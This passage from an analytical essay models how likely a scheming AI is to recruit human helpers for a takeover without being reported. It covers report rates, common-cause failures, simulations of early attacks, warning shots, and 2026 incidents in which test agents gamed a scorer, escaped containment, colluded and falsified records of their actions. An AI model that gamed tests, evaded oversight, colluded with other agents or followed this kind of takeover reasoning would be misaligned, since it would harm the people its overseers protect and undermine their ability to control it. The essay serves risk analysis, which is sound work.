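P(all k roles filled) = (1 − (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>)<sup>k</sup>

With the sceptic's six roles and 70% acceptance rate, asking two people for each role raises the chance of filling them all from 12% to 57%, and asking three raises it to 85%.

The improvement is far larger when people rarely agree. At an acceptance rate of 5%, making 100 approaches for each role instead of one raises the chance of filling every role from about one in 64 million to 96%. For an acceptance rate a, about 3/a approaches give a 95% chance of filling a single role. That means 60 approaches at a rate of 5%, 300 at 1%, and 30,000 at 0.01%, the bottom of the range for knowing accomplices. Software that can hold thousands of conversations at once might manage even 30,000.

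So if failed attempts do the AI no harm, the defenders can easily answer the objection. The sceptic can still object that some roles have few candidates. If only five officials have the authority that a plan requires, and each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing, the AI has a 41% chance of recruiting at least one, and it has nobody else to ask if all five refuse.

### When one report ends the plan

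Now suppose that any report ends the takeover attempt. Each person the AI approaches does the task with probability *a*, alerts others with probability *r*, or does neither. (Someone who takes the job and then calls the police counts as a report.) The AI asks one person at a time and stops when somebody agrees.

Let P be the probability that the AI fills the role before anyone reports it.

1. The first person agrees with probability a, and the role is full.
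2. With probability 1 − a − r, the first person neither agrees nor reports. The AI is then back where it started, with the same chance P of succeeding from there.
3. Therefore P = a + (1 − a − r) × P.
4. Solving for P gives P = a/(a + r).

For a plan with k roles, all equally hard to fill:

P(all k roles filled with no report) = (a/(a + r))<sup>k</sup>

If the AI can ask again after a refusal, the sceptic's six roles and 70% acceptance rate, with a report rate of 5%, give the plan a (0.7/0.75)<sup>6</sup>, or about 66%, chance of success. The chance was 12% with one approach for each role because the plan failed if anyone asked didn't do the task, and 30% don't. With repeated attempts, only the 5% who report make it fail.

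The formula depends only on the ratio of *a* to *r*. An acceptance rate of 7% and a report rate of 0.5% would also give 66%, though the AI would have to ask roughly ten times as many people.

| People who agree for each one who reports | 1 role | 6 roles | 20 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every 13 reports | 7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.6% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 2.6% |
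| 14 | 93% | 66% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% | 82% |

The top row uses the ratio of reports to recruits in the Ukrainian figures. The second row is the most favourable case for an AI seeking knowing accomplices, and the third is the least favourable for one using unwitting helpers. On these assumptions, a plan that needs six unwitting helpers has at least a 33% chance of filling its roles without a report, while a plan that needs two knowing accomplices has at most a 25% chance. What the helpers know can therefore matter more than how many the plan needs.

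The number of roles still matters. Each role multiplies the probability of success by a/(a + r), rather than by *a* as in the original objection. If people report very rarely, this factor is so close to one that a plan could have dozens of roles, but if reports are as common as acceptances, a plan with three or four roles would probably fail.

A shortage of candidates lowers all these figures. When only m people could fill a role, the probability becomes:

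P = (a/(a + r)) × (1 − (1 − a − r)<sup>m</sup>)

If each candidate has a 10% chance of accepting and a 1% chance of reporting the AI, an AI with unlimited candidates has a 91% chance of filling the role without being reported. That chance falls to 82% with twenty candidates and 40% with five. A plan can therefore fail because one specialised role has few candidates, even if the other roles are easy to fill.

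The formulas leave out leaks by people already recruited, which makes their estimate of the AI's chance of success somewhat too high. They also treat every report as the end of the plan, although police may ignore a report or not understand it. This lowers the estimate, probably by more than the omitted leaks raise it.

### Asking many people at once

An AI that expects a rival to act first, or its own developers to replace it, might not have months to ask people one at a time. It could ask everyone at once instead, but then it couldn't stop when somebody agreed, because it would already have sent the other requests.

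The AI needs at least one person to agree and nobody to report. The chance that none of *n* people report is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. In some of those cases nobody agrees either, which happens with probability (1 − a − r)<sup>n</sup>. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

P(one role filled with no report) = (1 − r)<sup>n</sup> − (1 − a − r)<sup>n</sup>

At an acceptance rate of 10% and a report rate of 1%, the results are:

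| People asked at once | Chance of filling the role with no report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 23 | 72.5% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

The probability peaks at 23 people. Up to that point, each extra person adds more to the chance that someone agrees than to the chance that someone reports the attempt. By then somebody has very probably agreed, so asking more people mostly adds to the risk of being reported.

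The best possible result from asking people at once is well below the 91% that the AI could get by asking them in turn, and the gap widens over six roles. Asking in turn gives about a 56% chance of filling all six roles without a report, while asking 23 people at once for each role gives about 15%. Mixtures of the two methods fall in between. Asking 23 people at once also produces an average of 2.3 acceptances for a role that needs one person, and the extra recruits could leak the plan.

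Running a thousand plans at once has the same problem. If each plan involves approaching just one person, and each approach has a 1% chance of being reported, the chance that none is reported is about 0.004%. With a 0.01% chance of a report per approach, the bottom of the range for unwitting helpers, it is 90%. A thousand plans would therefore help an AI whose requests looked completely ordinary, or whose plans were so separate that discovering one revealed nothing about the rest. For any other AI, the extra plans could easily lower the chance of success.

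### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Every calculation so far has assumed that attempts are independent, but they probably aren't. They may share a *common cause*, a single fact that makes many attempts succeed or fail together. The AI's capability could be one, since an AI persuasive enough to fill one role is probably persuasive enough to fill the next.

Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is capable. If it is, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, and if it isn't, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.05. Before anyone knows which kind of AI it is, each attempt has a 50% chance. If a plan requires six steps, the chance that all of them succeed is:

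½ × 0.95<sup>6</sup> + ½ × 0.05<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.37

If the AI instead has six alternatives and needs only one to work, it fails only when all six fail:

1 − (½ × 0.05<sup>6</sup> + ½ × 0.95<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 0.63

| | If attempts are independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All six required steps succeed | 1.6% | 37% |
| At least one of six alternatives succeeds | 98% | 63% |

Assuming independence leads both sceptics and defenders to exaggerate their case. A sceptic who multiplies six probabilities of 50% underestimates the plan's chance of success by a factor of more than twenty. A defender who counts six alternatives at 50% each makes success look almost certain, even though the AI fails more than a third of the time.

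This is the conditioning error from the multiple-stage fallacy, and it affects both sides. If the first attempt succeeds, the AI is very probably the capable kind, and the next one's chance of success rises from 50% to about 90%. If the first attempt fails, that chance falls to about 10%. The defender's second and third alternatives come into play only after a failure, when there is already some reason to expect them to fail too. With this common cause, an AI would need 68 alternatives to reach the 98% chance of success that six independent ones would give.

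Common causes also change the calculation when it includes reports. Suppose a sceptic thinks it equally likely that a hundred people agree for each one who reports, or that only one does. The chance of filling a single role is then about 75%. Raising this to the sixth power gives 17% for six roles, but that assumes the ratio varies independently from role to role. If the same ratio applies to all six, the chance is 48%, nearly all of it from the case in which people rarely report.

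Asking more people helps less when an unknown fact affects all their answers. Differences between individuals alone don't have this effect. If one person in ten would always agree and the other nine never would, asking twenty strangers at random still amounts to twenty independent attempts at 10%. But suppose nobody knows whether people would find the request disturbing, so the acceptance rate is equally likely to be 40% or 0.1%. The average is about 20%, and at least one of twenty independent attempts at 20% would almost certainly succeed. The true chance that at least one person agrees is only 51%, because in half the cases practically everyone refuses for the same reason.

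Some measured evidence of how much this matters comes from AI systems attempting problems, though not from people receiving requests. In *CUA-SWE*, GPT-6-Astra attempted each game task three times and solved 37.9% of the tasks on the first attempt. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, it would have solved about 76% of the tasks at least once and 5% every time. It actually solved 62.1% at least once and 34.5% every time. The second attempt added six tasks to the eleven already solved, and the third added only one.

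The benchmark had only 29 game tasks, so the exact percentages could easily have been different. But the direction is what one would expect, because some tasks are much harder than others and remain hard on the third attempt.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern for much larger numbers of attempts at solving mathematical problems and at jailbreaking models (getting them to break their own rules). On any one problem, each extra attempt cuts the chance that every attempt fails by a constant factor, as in the formula 1 − (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>. The average failure rate across many problems can fall far more slowly, because the easy problems are soon solved and the nearly impossible ones remain. One of the models tested did not show this slower decline on jailbreaks because it had too few nearly impossible cases.

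*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates how many more attempts the slower pattern requires. If the failure rate after n attempts is proportional to n<sup>−α</sup>, halving it takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as many attempts. When α is 0.5, that is four times as many, so an AI that had made 100 attempts would need 400 in total to halve its failure rate and 1,600 to halve it again.

The roles in a takeover plan presumably vary in difficulty too, and a plan that needs all of them is no more likely to succeed than the AI is to fill the hardest one. The AI will fill the easy roles after a few more approaches. Nearly all the extra attempts will then go into the hardest role, where each has very little chance of success and may be reported.

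### Three hydraulic systems and one engine

Engineers have studied common causes of failure for decades because they rely on redundancy, meaning spare parts that can take over when others fail. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, burst at cruising altitude. The aircraft had three independent hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces. O'Connor and Lloyd (2008), in *No Left Turns*, a presentation for NASA managers, describe how engine fragments disabled all three. The fluid drained within two minutes.

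The flight manual explained what to do after losing one or two of the hydraulic systems, but not all three. The crew steered towards an airport using only the throttles of the two remaining engines, and 111 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, the debris had more energy than the protection around the hydraulic systems could withstand. The systems were independent as long as their failures had separate causes, but all three ran close enough to the same engine for one accident to destroy them.

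MIT OpenCourseWare's *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes, gives a simple way to include such accidents in a calculation. Suppose ten components each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>. If there is also a common cause that is only a hundredth as likely as one component's failure but destroys all ten, the chance of losing everything rises to about 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is ten thousand trillion times higher, and adding an eleventh component would barely change it.

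An AI's approaches to different people are redundant in the same sense, and several single events could defeat them all. Its developers might notice something odd and shut it down, or one report might lead investigators to everything else it had been doing. If *c* is the probability of some such event, and approaches are otherwise free:

P(role filled) = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>)

The result never exceeds 1 − c, however large n becomes. If there is a 30% chance that something defeats every approach, a million approaches can't raise the AI's chance of success above 70%.

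The same reasoning limits how low a sceptic's estimate can go. Soares recognised this limit in his own argument, which multiplies humanity's chances of passing many separate tests. He asked whether he was committing the dual of the multiple-stage fallacy, and agreed that the tests are correlated, mainly through the general competence of governments and institutions. He therefore accepted that listing more problems could not lower the probability of survival below the probability that he was wrong about that competence. But he thought he was unlikely to be wrong, partly because of how the United States had handled COVID-19.

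A sceptic about human helpers should accept a similar limit. However many roles a plan needs, its chances can't fall far below the probability that the sceptic is wrong about people in general and nearly everyone would do what a capable AI asked without reporting it. Someone who puts that probability at 10% should not give a plan with twenty roles a one-in-a-million chance.

Having many AIs doesn't necessarily mean having independent attempts either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always went wrong together. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Consulting all three models was only slightly more informative than consulting one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong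 answer, especially if they come from the same developer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

If this pattern extends to planning, a second rogue AI would tend to misjudge people in the same way as the first, and would be trying after the first had failed. But people who use AI to detect suspicious activity would have the same problem. If several monitoring systems shared a blind spot, a request that got past one would probably get past them all.

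### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which someone makes an event look probable by adding up too many high estimates. When several routes to an outcome are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen together, their probabilities add:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

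Suppose there are ten such routes, each with a true chance of 3%, for a total of 30%. A forecaster who gives each one 8% gets a total of 80%. Both figures seem reasonable for a vague possibility, so few readers would notice the mistake in any one estimate. The post adds that people seldom write down such a sum. They usually just say that a case "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large total. The post also says that this is a fallacy only if the estimates are too high.

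Sotala's scenarios show how easily this could happen. His summary table lists two levels of advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, and either one AI or several, which makes 324 possible combinations. These aren't independent, because they all require somebody to build an AI that turns against people. Sotala doesn't calculate a combined probability, but someone who treated the combinations as independent, and gave each a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, would wrongly conclude that the chance of at least one catastrophe was 96%.

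A commenter on the post about the reverse fallacy pointed out that every disjunctive argument is also a conjunctive argument about the opposite outcome. If any one of six alternatives would give an AI control, humanity keeps control only if all six fail. This is why the two halves of the capable-AI example mirrored each other, and why Soares could call his argument disjunctive while listing all the things that have to go right.

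*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a doubter, uses this to apply Yudkowsky's charge to pessimists. The pessimist argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than humans, and that developers must handle them all correctly on the first attempt. The doubter replies that 24 steps at 95% each give only a 29% chance of success. Reaching 90% would require 99.6% per step, which looks absurdly confident. The doubter takes this to suggest that the steps were never independent. The same argument could have been made to claim that image generators were impossible, since they had to learn separately to draw hands, birds and pleasing combinations of colours.

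The image generators are a good reason to be wary of the method, but they don't show that alignment leaves as much room for error. One commenter on the dialogue suggested looking at how developers handle the early steps. A team will probably prevent the next problem if it has prevented every small one so far, and probably won't if it has noticed each one only after it happened.

Another commenter on the reverse fallacy noted that people usually state disjunctive arguments conditionally: A is fairly likely, and even if A fails, B is fairly likely. Written out, the rule is:

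P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A) × P(not C given neither A nor B)

This version is correct whether or not the routes are independent, but it is hard to apply honestly, because estimating the chance that a second approach works if the first fails requires imagining why the first one failed. If the first person was busy that week, the estimate for the next person needn't change much. But if twenty people have found the request alarming, one of them may already have called the police, and the estimate for the twenty-first should be very low.

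## Judging what happens once the plan is discovered

The sceptic's last premise is that exposure ends the plan. In the calculations for repeated attempts, a single call to the police therefore stopped everything. But police get many strange calls and can't follow up all of them. A report endangers the AI only if the people who receive it take several further steps.

### Five steps from a report to a shutdown

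Suppose a courier tells the police that an anonymous client paid far too much to have a box moved. For that call to end a takeover plan:

1. Somebody has to believe the report.
2. Investigators have to trace the request to an AI.
3. They have to realise that the request is part of a larger plan.
4. People with enough authority have to act.
5. Their action has to work, and in time.

The stopping probability, *f*, is the chance that all five happen. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, *f* is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

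A defender who says that exposure probably wouldn't stop an AI is therefore using the sceptic's method. The sceptic multiplies the probabilities of getting each thing the AI needs from its helpers, and the defender does the same for what humanity needs from its police, companies and governments.

The formula for asking one person at a time changes very little. If only a fraction *f* of reports end the plan, and the AI carries on after the others, then *f* × *r* takes the place of *r*:

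P(one role filled before anyone stops the plan) = a/(a + f × r)

The effect can be large for a plan with many roles. The table below is for a plan with six roles, in which one person reports the AI for every person who agrees.

| Chance of each of the five steps | f | Chance of filling all six roles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 77% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 3% | 83% |

Someone who thinks institutions are fairly competent and someone who thinks each step is a coin toss will disagree completely about this plan, even if they agree on how people would respond to the AI's requests.

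The defender's list is open to the same criticisms as the sceptic's. Not every step is necessary. Police who have never thought about AI could arrest the one technician a plan can't replace, and a developer might switch off a misbehaving model without learning what it was planning. Later steps also become easier once earlier ones succeed, because evidence that convinces investigators will probably convince their superiors too.

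The outcomes of different reports may also share a common cause. Suppose *f* is 80% if the authorities take AI plots seriously and 2% if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. The plan in the table then has about a 46% chance of filling its roles. Using the average *f* of 41% for every report would give only 13%.

What the helper knows affects which step is hardest. The police can easily believe an unwitting helper who says a job seemed odd, but they have little reason to suspect an AI, let alone a takeover. A knowing accomplice can explain the whole plan, which completes the second and third steps, but may sound deluded.

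### Flawed AIs that attack too early

People might be much better at all five steps if they had already seen an AI plot fail. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that they probably will have seen one. The title refers to a video of an online game in which one player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and ruins the plan. titotal expects flawed AIs to ruin more capable AIs' plans in the same way.

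A scheming AI has to decide when to attack. Waiting lets it gather resources, but its developers may replace it or a rival may move first. It therefore has to estimate how much preparation it needs, which is very hard because the answer depends on the whole world. If many AIs are scheming, the one with the most optimistic estimate will attack first, so the quality of the typical estimate hardly matters.

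titotal illustrates this with simulations, and warns readers not to treat them as serious predictions. In the simplest, a thousand AIs each need ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, say 80%. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Each AI attacks when its own estimate runs out.

| Set-up | First attack |
|---|---|
| 1,000 schemers, all present from the start | Most often after about 3.8 years |
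| 10 schemers | Most often after about 7.5 years, and almost never well prepared |
| 3 schemers | A reasonable chance of being on time |
| New AIs released over 5 years; time needed falls from 10 years to 1, standard deviation from 3 years to 1 | Median of 1.7 years, and 7.6 years too early |
| New AIs released over 50 years; time needed falls from 100 years to 1, standard deviation from 10 years to 0.1 | A well-prepared AI attacks first |
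| The same, but time needed starts at 70 years | Too early again |

The first three results follow from simple probability. Each AI has an even chance of being too optimistic, so the chance that none is too optimistic is ½<sup>n</sup>, or 12.5% for three AIs and about 0.1% for ten. The lowest of a thousand estimates is usually about three standard deviations below the average, so the first attack comes about six years early.

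The AIs win only in the fifth set-up, where the early models are badly overconfident, but even their overconfident plans take decades, and better models arrive in the meantime. titotal concludes that an AI wins when capabilities improve quickly and the early errors aren't too large, but thinks this combination is unlikely.

The simulations depend heavily on assuming that the AIs make independent errors. If their errors were as correlated as those of the models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, their estimates would differ much less, and the typical first attack among a thousand AIs would come after about seven years instead of four. It would still be early, but by three years instead of six. Copies of a single model might all make nearly the same estimate, in which case a thousand of them would behave more like a single schemer.

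The argument also depends on an early attack failing, and the model doesn't calculate how often that would happen. An AI that had only four of the ten years it needed would presumably have much less than an 80% chance of winning, but its chance might not be negligible. titotal accepts that the argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable almost overnight. A very cautious AI might also wait until it was nearly certain to win, though titotal doubts that every AI would be so patient.

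titotal expects a strong reaction to even a small attack. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and Chernobyl held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. The warning need not come from a rebellion either. A well-meaning AI that killed people by mistake could frighten the public just as much.

For a plan with human helpers, a warning shot would raise *r* as well as *f*. If clumsy AIs had already tried to recruit people and failed, other countries might run public campaigns like Ukraine's, and people would then recognise a more capable AI's attempts to recruit them.

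### Recognising a warning

Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, objects that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw, not something they observe. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone can call it a minor bug. Promising to worry about AI after seeing a warning shot is therefore circular, because people will only count an event as a warning shot if it convinces them to worry.

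Gwern also expects failed attempts to look silly. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so people found them funny and made memes of them. Engineers patched the behaviour, and people got so used to it that later examples were no longer news. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a similar history of near misses that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed.

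This is a serious problem for titotal, because the AIs most likely to attack first are also the most likely to look ridiculous. A message from an incompetent AI asking a stranger to help it take over the world would probably end up in a spam folder. titotal concedes that one feeble attack might make people complacent, but can't believe that they would ignore a series of attacks, each stronger than the last. Gwern's examples suggest that people may get used to attacks most easily when they escalate gradually.

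Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book. They think a superintelligence would never make a clumsy first attempt, so any warning must come from a much weaker AI. People could draw the wrong lesson from such a warning. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a bioweapon, for example, the AI's developers might argue for building a smarter one that would see through the trick.

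Their main precedent is COVID-19. The virus may have escaped from a laboratory, but that possibility did not end research that makes viruses more dangerous, which was continuing around the world with few restrictions in August 2025. They also mention 11 September, but unlike titotal, they take it to show that a frightened government may do a great deal without addressing the cause. The United States responded by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

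A 2026 analysis by supporters of a halt to AI development sets out what a useful warning would require. The event has to happen early enough to matter, and it has to be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against AI development as a result, and somebody needs to have a suitable policy ready. A pandemic that began with AI assistance would be shocking, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. The analysis concludes that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response.

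Both sides choose their precedents, and nobody has counted how often disasters in general lead to effective reform. Most of this debate is also about more than stopping one plan. The pessimists want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and a warning can fail to achieve that but still lead a company to switch off the AI that caused it. Their arguments therefore count more against titotal's hope that early failures would prevent later attempts than against a high *f* for the plan people have just discovered.

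### Agreeing to a shutdown and carrying it out

One defender's thought experiment, however, is about a discovered AI that people want to stop. In it, a superintelligence loose on the internet can copy itself but has no new technology, so it has to make money, hire people and gain influence by ordinary means. The defender gives two reasons for thinking that it could operate fairly openly, though many people assume it would have to hide.

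People would probably not agree to shut the AI down. Companies would be doing profitable business with it, some commentators would think the danger exaggerated, and others would be taking its money. The AI could also join the debate. Even if most people wanted to stop it, they would have no obvious way to do so. Copies of it would be running on machines all over the world, with no central computer to unplug, and few governments would switch off the internet to reach them.

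If this is right, the fourth and fifth steps are unlikely, so the plan barely depends on secrecy. An AI that can recruit openly could approach as many people as it liked, as Karnofsky's AIs do when they promise their allies better treatment. But the argument begins with an AI that has already escaped, spread and become rich. An AI that still runs only on its developer's servers can't rely on copies elsewhere, and may need human helpers to make them.

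In a role-playing exercise in Washington, the players discovered that an AI had gone rogue but failed to stop it. The exercise was based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. According to one participant, the AI's behaviour was impossible to miss, and the players shut AI down internationally by unplugging the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone else. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped to fight it.

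No real AI demonstrated that it could do this. The players decided who would probably win, so the exercise is evidence of what informed people believe. Still, it gives a plausible example in which the first four steps have a high probability and the fifth has a low one. The months of delay were also a weakness in the exercise, which governments could reduce by preparing to act faster.

The fifth step probably becomes harder over time. In *Q&A* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describe five levels of severity for losing control of an AI. At the third level, people can still intervene and reverse the problem. At the fourth, the AI may be hiding its actions and working against safety measures, and people may no longer be able to change course. The researchers expect control to erode gradually, and note that people often dismiss the early signs as glitches.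 If so, reports are most useful to the authorities early on, when the signs are hardest to interpret.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills, not to take over, and were looking for information on how an automated scorer would grade them. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

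The agents recruited one another, sometimes pressing an agent to ruin its own test for the good of the group, but they don't appear to have recruited any people. They came closest to using human helpers when they asked for access to restricted datasets. They received it in a few cases, and any person who approved such a request would have unwittingly helped them in a very small way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent also suggested emailing a dataset's owner, and another told it not to.

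So the incident doesn't help us estimate *a*, but it does show how people respond when they find AI agents doing something they shouldn't.

| Date | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reaching the internet and exchanging messages without permission |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; security staff make repairs, and OpenAI allows the tests to restart |
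| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI makes the connection, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |

About eight weeks passed between the first sign and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The difficulty was in the third step. Staff saw the forbidden activity in May and believed what they saw, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that agents were working together or why that mattered. They repaired the damage, and the agents were communicating again within days.

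Hugging Face was much faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring noticed the intrusion. The company recognised the attacker as a system of AI agents, removed it and reported the incident to law enforcement. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so staff used a freely available model instead. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

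But after being expelled from Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and went further into it over the next six days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation at roughly ten days. For most of that time, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its source, and OpenAI, which could switch the agents off, didn't know that its own tests were responsible.

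Hugging Face's response was also only partly responsible for ending the intrusion. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control probably stopped them. A coincidence like that could lead people to overestimate *f* if they assume that every attack that ended after it was discovered ended because of the discovery.

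A takeover plan might be harder to notice. These agents wanted to deceive a scorer, not people, and made little effort to hide from OpenAI's staff. But they did learn to falsify some records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small tests of this. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents that ran on one of the two models involved in the attack to analyse it. They found no sign that the agents doing the analysis had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

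Other considerations suggest that *f* will be higher in future. OpenAI had not been running its usual monitoring on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and added stricter monitoring. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that one of the most serious alerts is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Still, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

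### Other companies and the authorities

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August.

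Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. So even a company with complete records, looking for a particular kind of event, could overlook one. Police looking into a courier's odd job would have far less evidence. But Anthropic might not have searched at all without OpenAI's announcement, so one exposure can lead people to discover others, which is bad for an AI pursuing several plans at once.

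American officials responded within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes two letters sent on 3 August. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data.

The essay contrasts this with the weak response to earlier incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several hacking operations. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and then interest faded. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The story received little attention. The essay suggests the July incidents had more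 effect partly because the companies themselves stressed how serious the incidents were.

If that is correct, *f* depends heavily on who makes the report. People listened when OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", but a stranger who earned €9 for an odd errand would not have that authority.

Europe responded more slowly. The European Commission had been able to enforce its AI rules against developers since 2 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission asked both companies for more information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It sent those requests in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was still assessing the answers on 6 December. Formal investigations might begin that month or in January and could lead to fines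 of up to 3% of yearly sales. However, the law exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers these tests.

Nearly twenty weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal case. The agents had stopped in July, so officials had no emergency to deal with. Officials might move much faster against an AI that was still active, but the record contains no example of a government stopping one. The people who stopped the agents in July worked for the companies that were running them or being attacked by them.

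### A plot needs secrecy only until it has succeeded

A correct and well-organised response is useless if it comes too late, as it did in the killing of Kim Jong-nam and the London warehouse fire. An AI's plan could likewise succeed despite being discovered if people could no longer take back control by then.

Suppose a report is equally likely to come at any point in a plan that lasts L days, and an effective response takes D days. If D is shorter than L, the share of reports that come early enough is:

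P(in time) = 1 − D/L

If responding to a report took ten days, about as long as OpenAI took to confirm that its models were behind the intrusion, 97% of reports would come in time to stop a one-year plan and 29% would come in time to stop a two-week plan. If it took five months, those figures would fall to 59% and zero.

Karnofsky's AIs, which gather allies and build a base, would have to survive a long period in which discovery could still hurt them. The person in Yudkowsky's example could mix the proteins in an afternoon, and everyone would die at the same time, so reporting it the next day might achieve nothing. If Fodor is right that such technology would take years to build, the authorities would have years to respond.

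The formula treats discovery as equally likely at every moment, which may overestimate how much time the authorities have to respond. An unwitting helper may become suspicious only near the end, when the purpose of the task becomes visible. Requests to knowing accomplices are alarming from the start, so reports of them should come earlier.

### How likely a report is to stop the AI

The following ranges for *f* are judgements. They assume that the AI still depends on computers people can find and switch off, and that its plan has at least several weeks left to run.

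| Person who reports or leaks | f | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting helper | 0.1–5% | Connecting an ordinary task to an AI and a larger plan |
| Paid helper who asks no questions | 0.5–20% | Tracing the client |
| Knowing accomplice, or someone asked to become one | 5–80% | Being believed |

The figures for unwitting helpers are low because OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what their own agents were doing, even though they had far better evidence than a courier could offer. A suspicious job gives the police more reason to look for the client, and they sometimes succeed, as in the London case. For a knowing accomplice, the range runs from a stranger with only a screenshot of an extraordinary message, at the bottom, to someone with documents or a trusted position, at the top.

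A recent warning shot would justify figures near the top of each range, especially if companies had rules for switching off a suspect AI before they fully understood it. If the AI has already copied itself to computers that nobody can find, *f* may be close to zero for all three, even if the report is convincing.

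## Finding the premise on which the answer depends

The acceptance rate, the report rate and the stopping probability all have wide ranges. Putting them into one formula shows which matter most to the plan's chances and why sceptics and defenders get such different answers.

### Counting the reports that would end the plan

The formula for asking people one at a time, when only a fraction *f* of reports end the plan, extends easily to *k* equally difficult roles:

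P(success) = (a/(a + rf))<sup>k</sup>

When *r* × *f* is small compared with *a*, this is close to:

P(success) ≈ exp(−krf/a)

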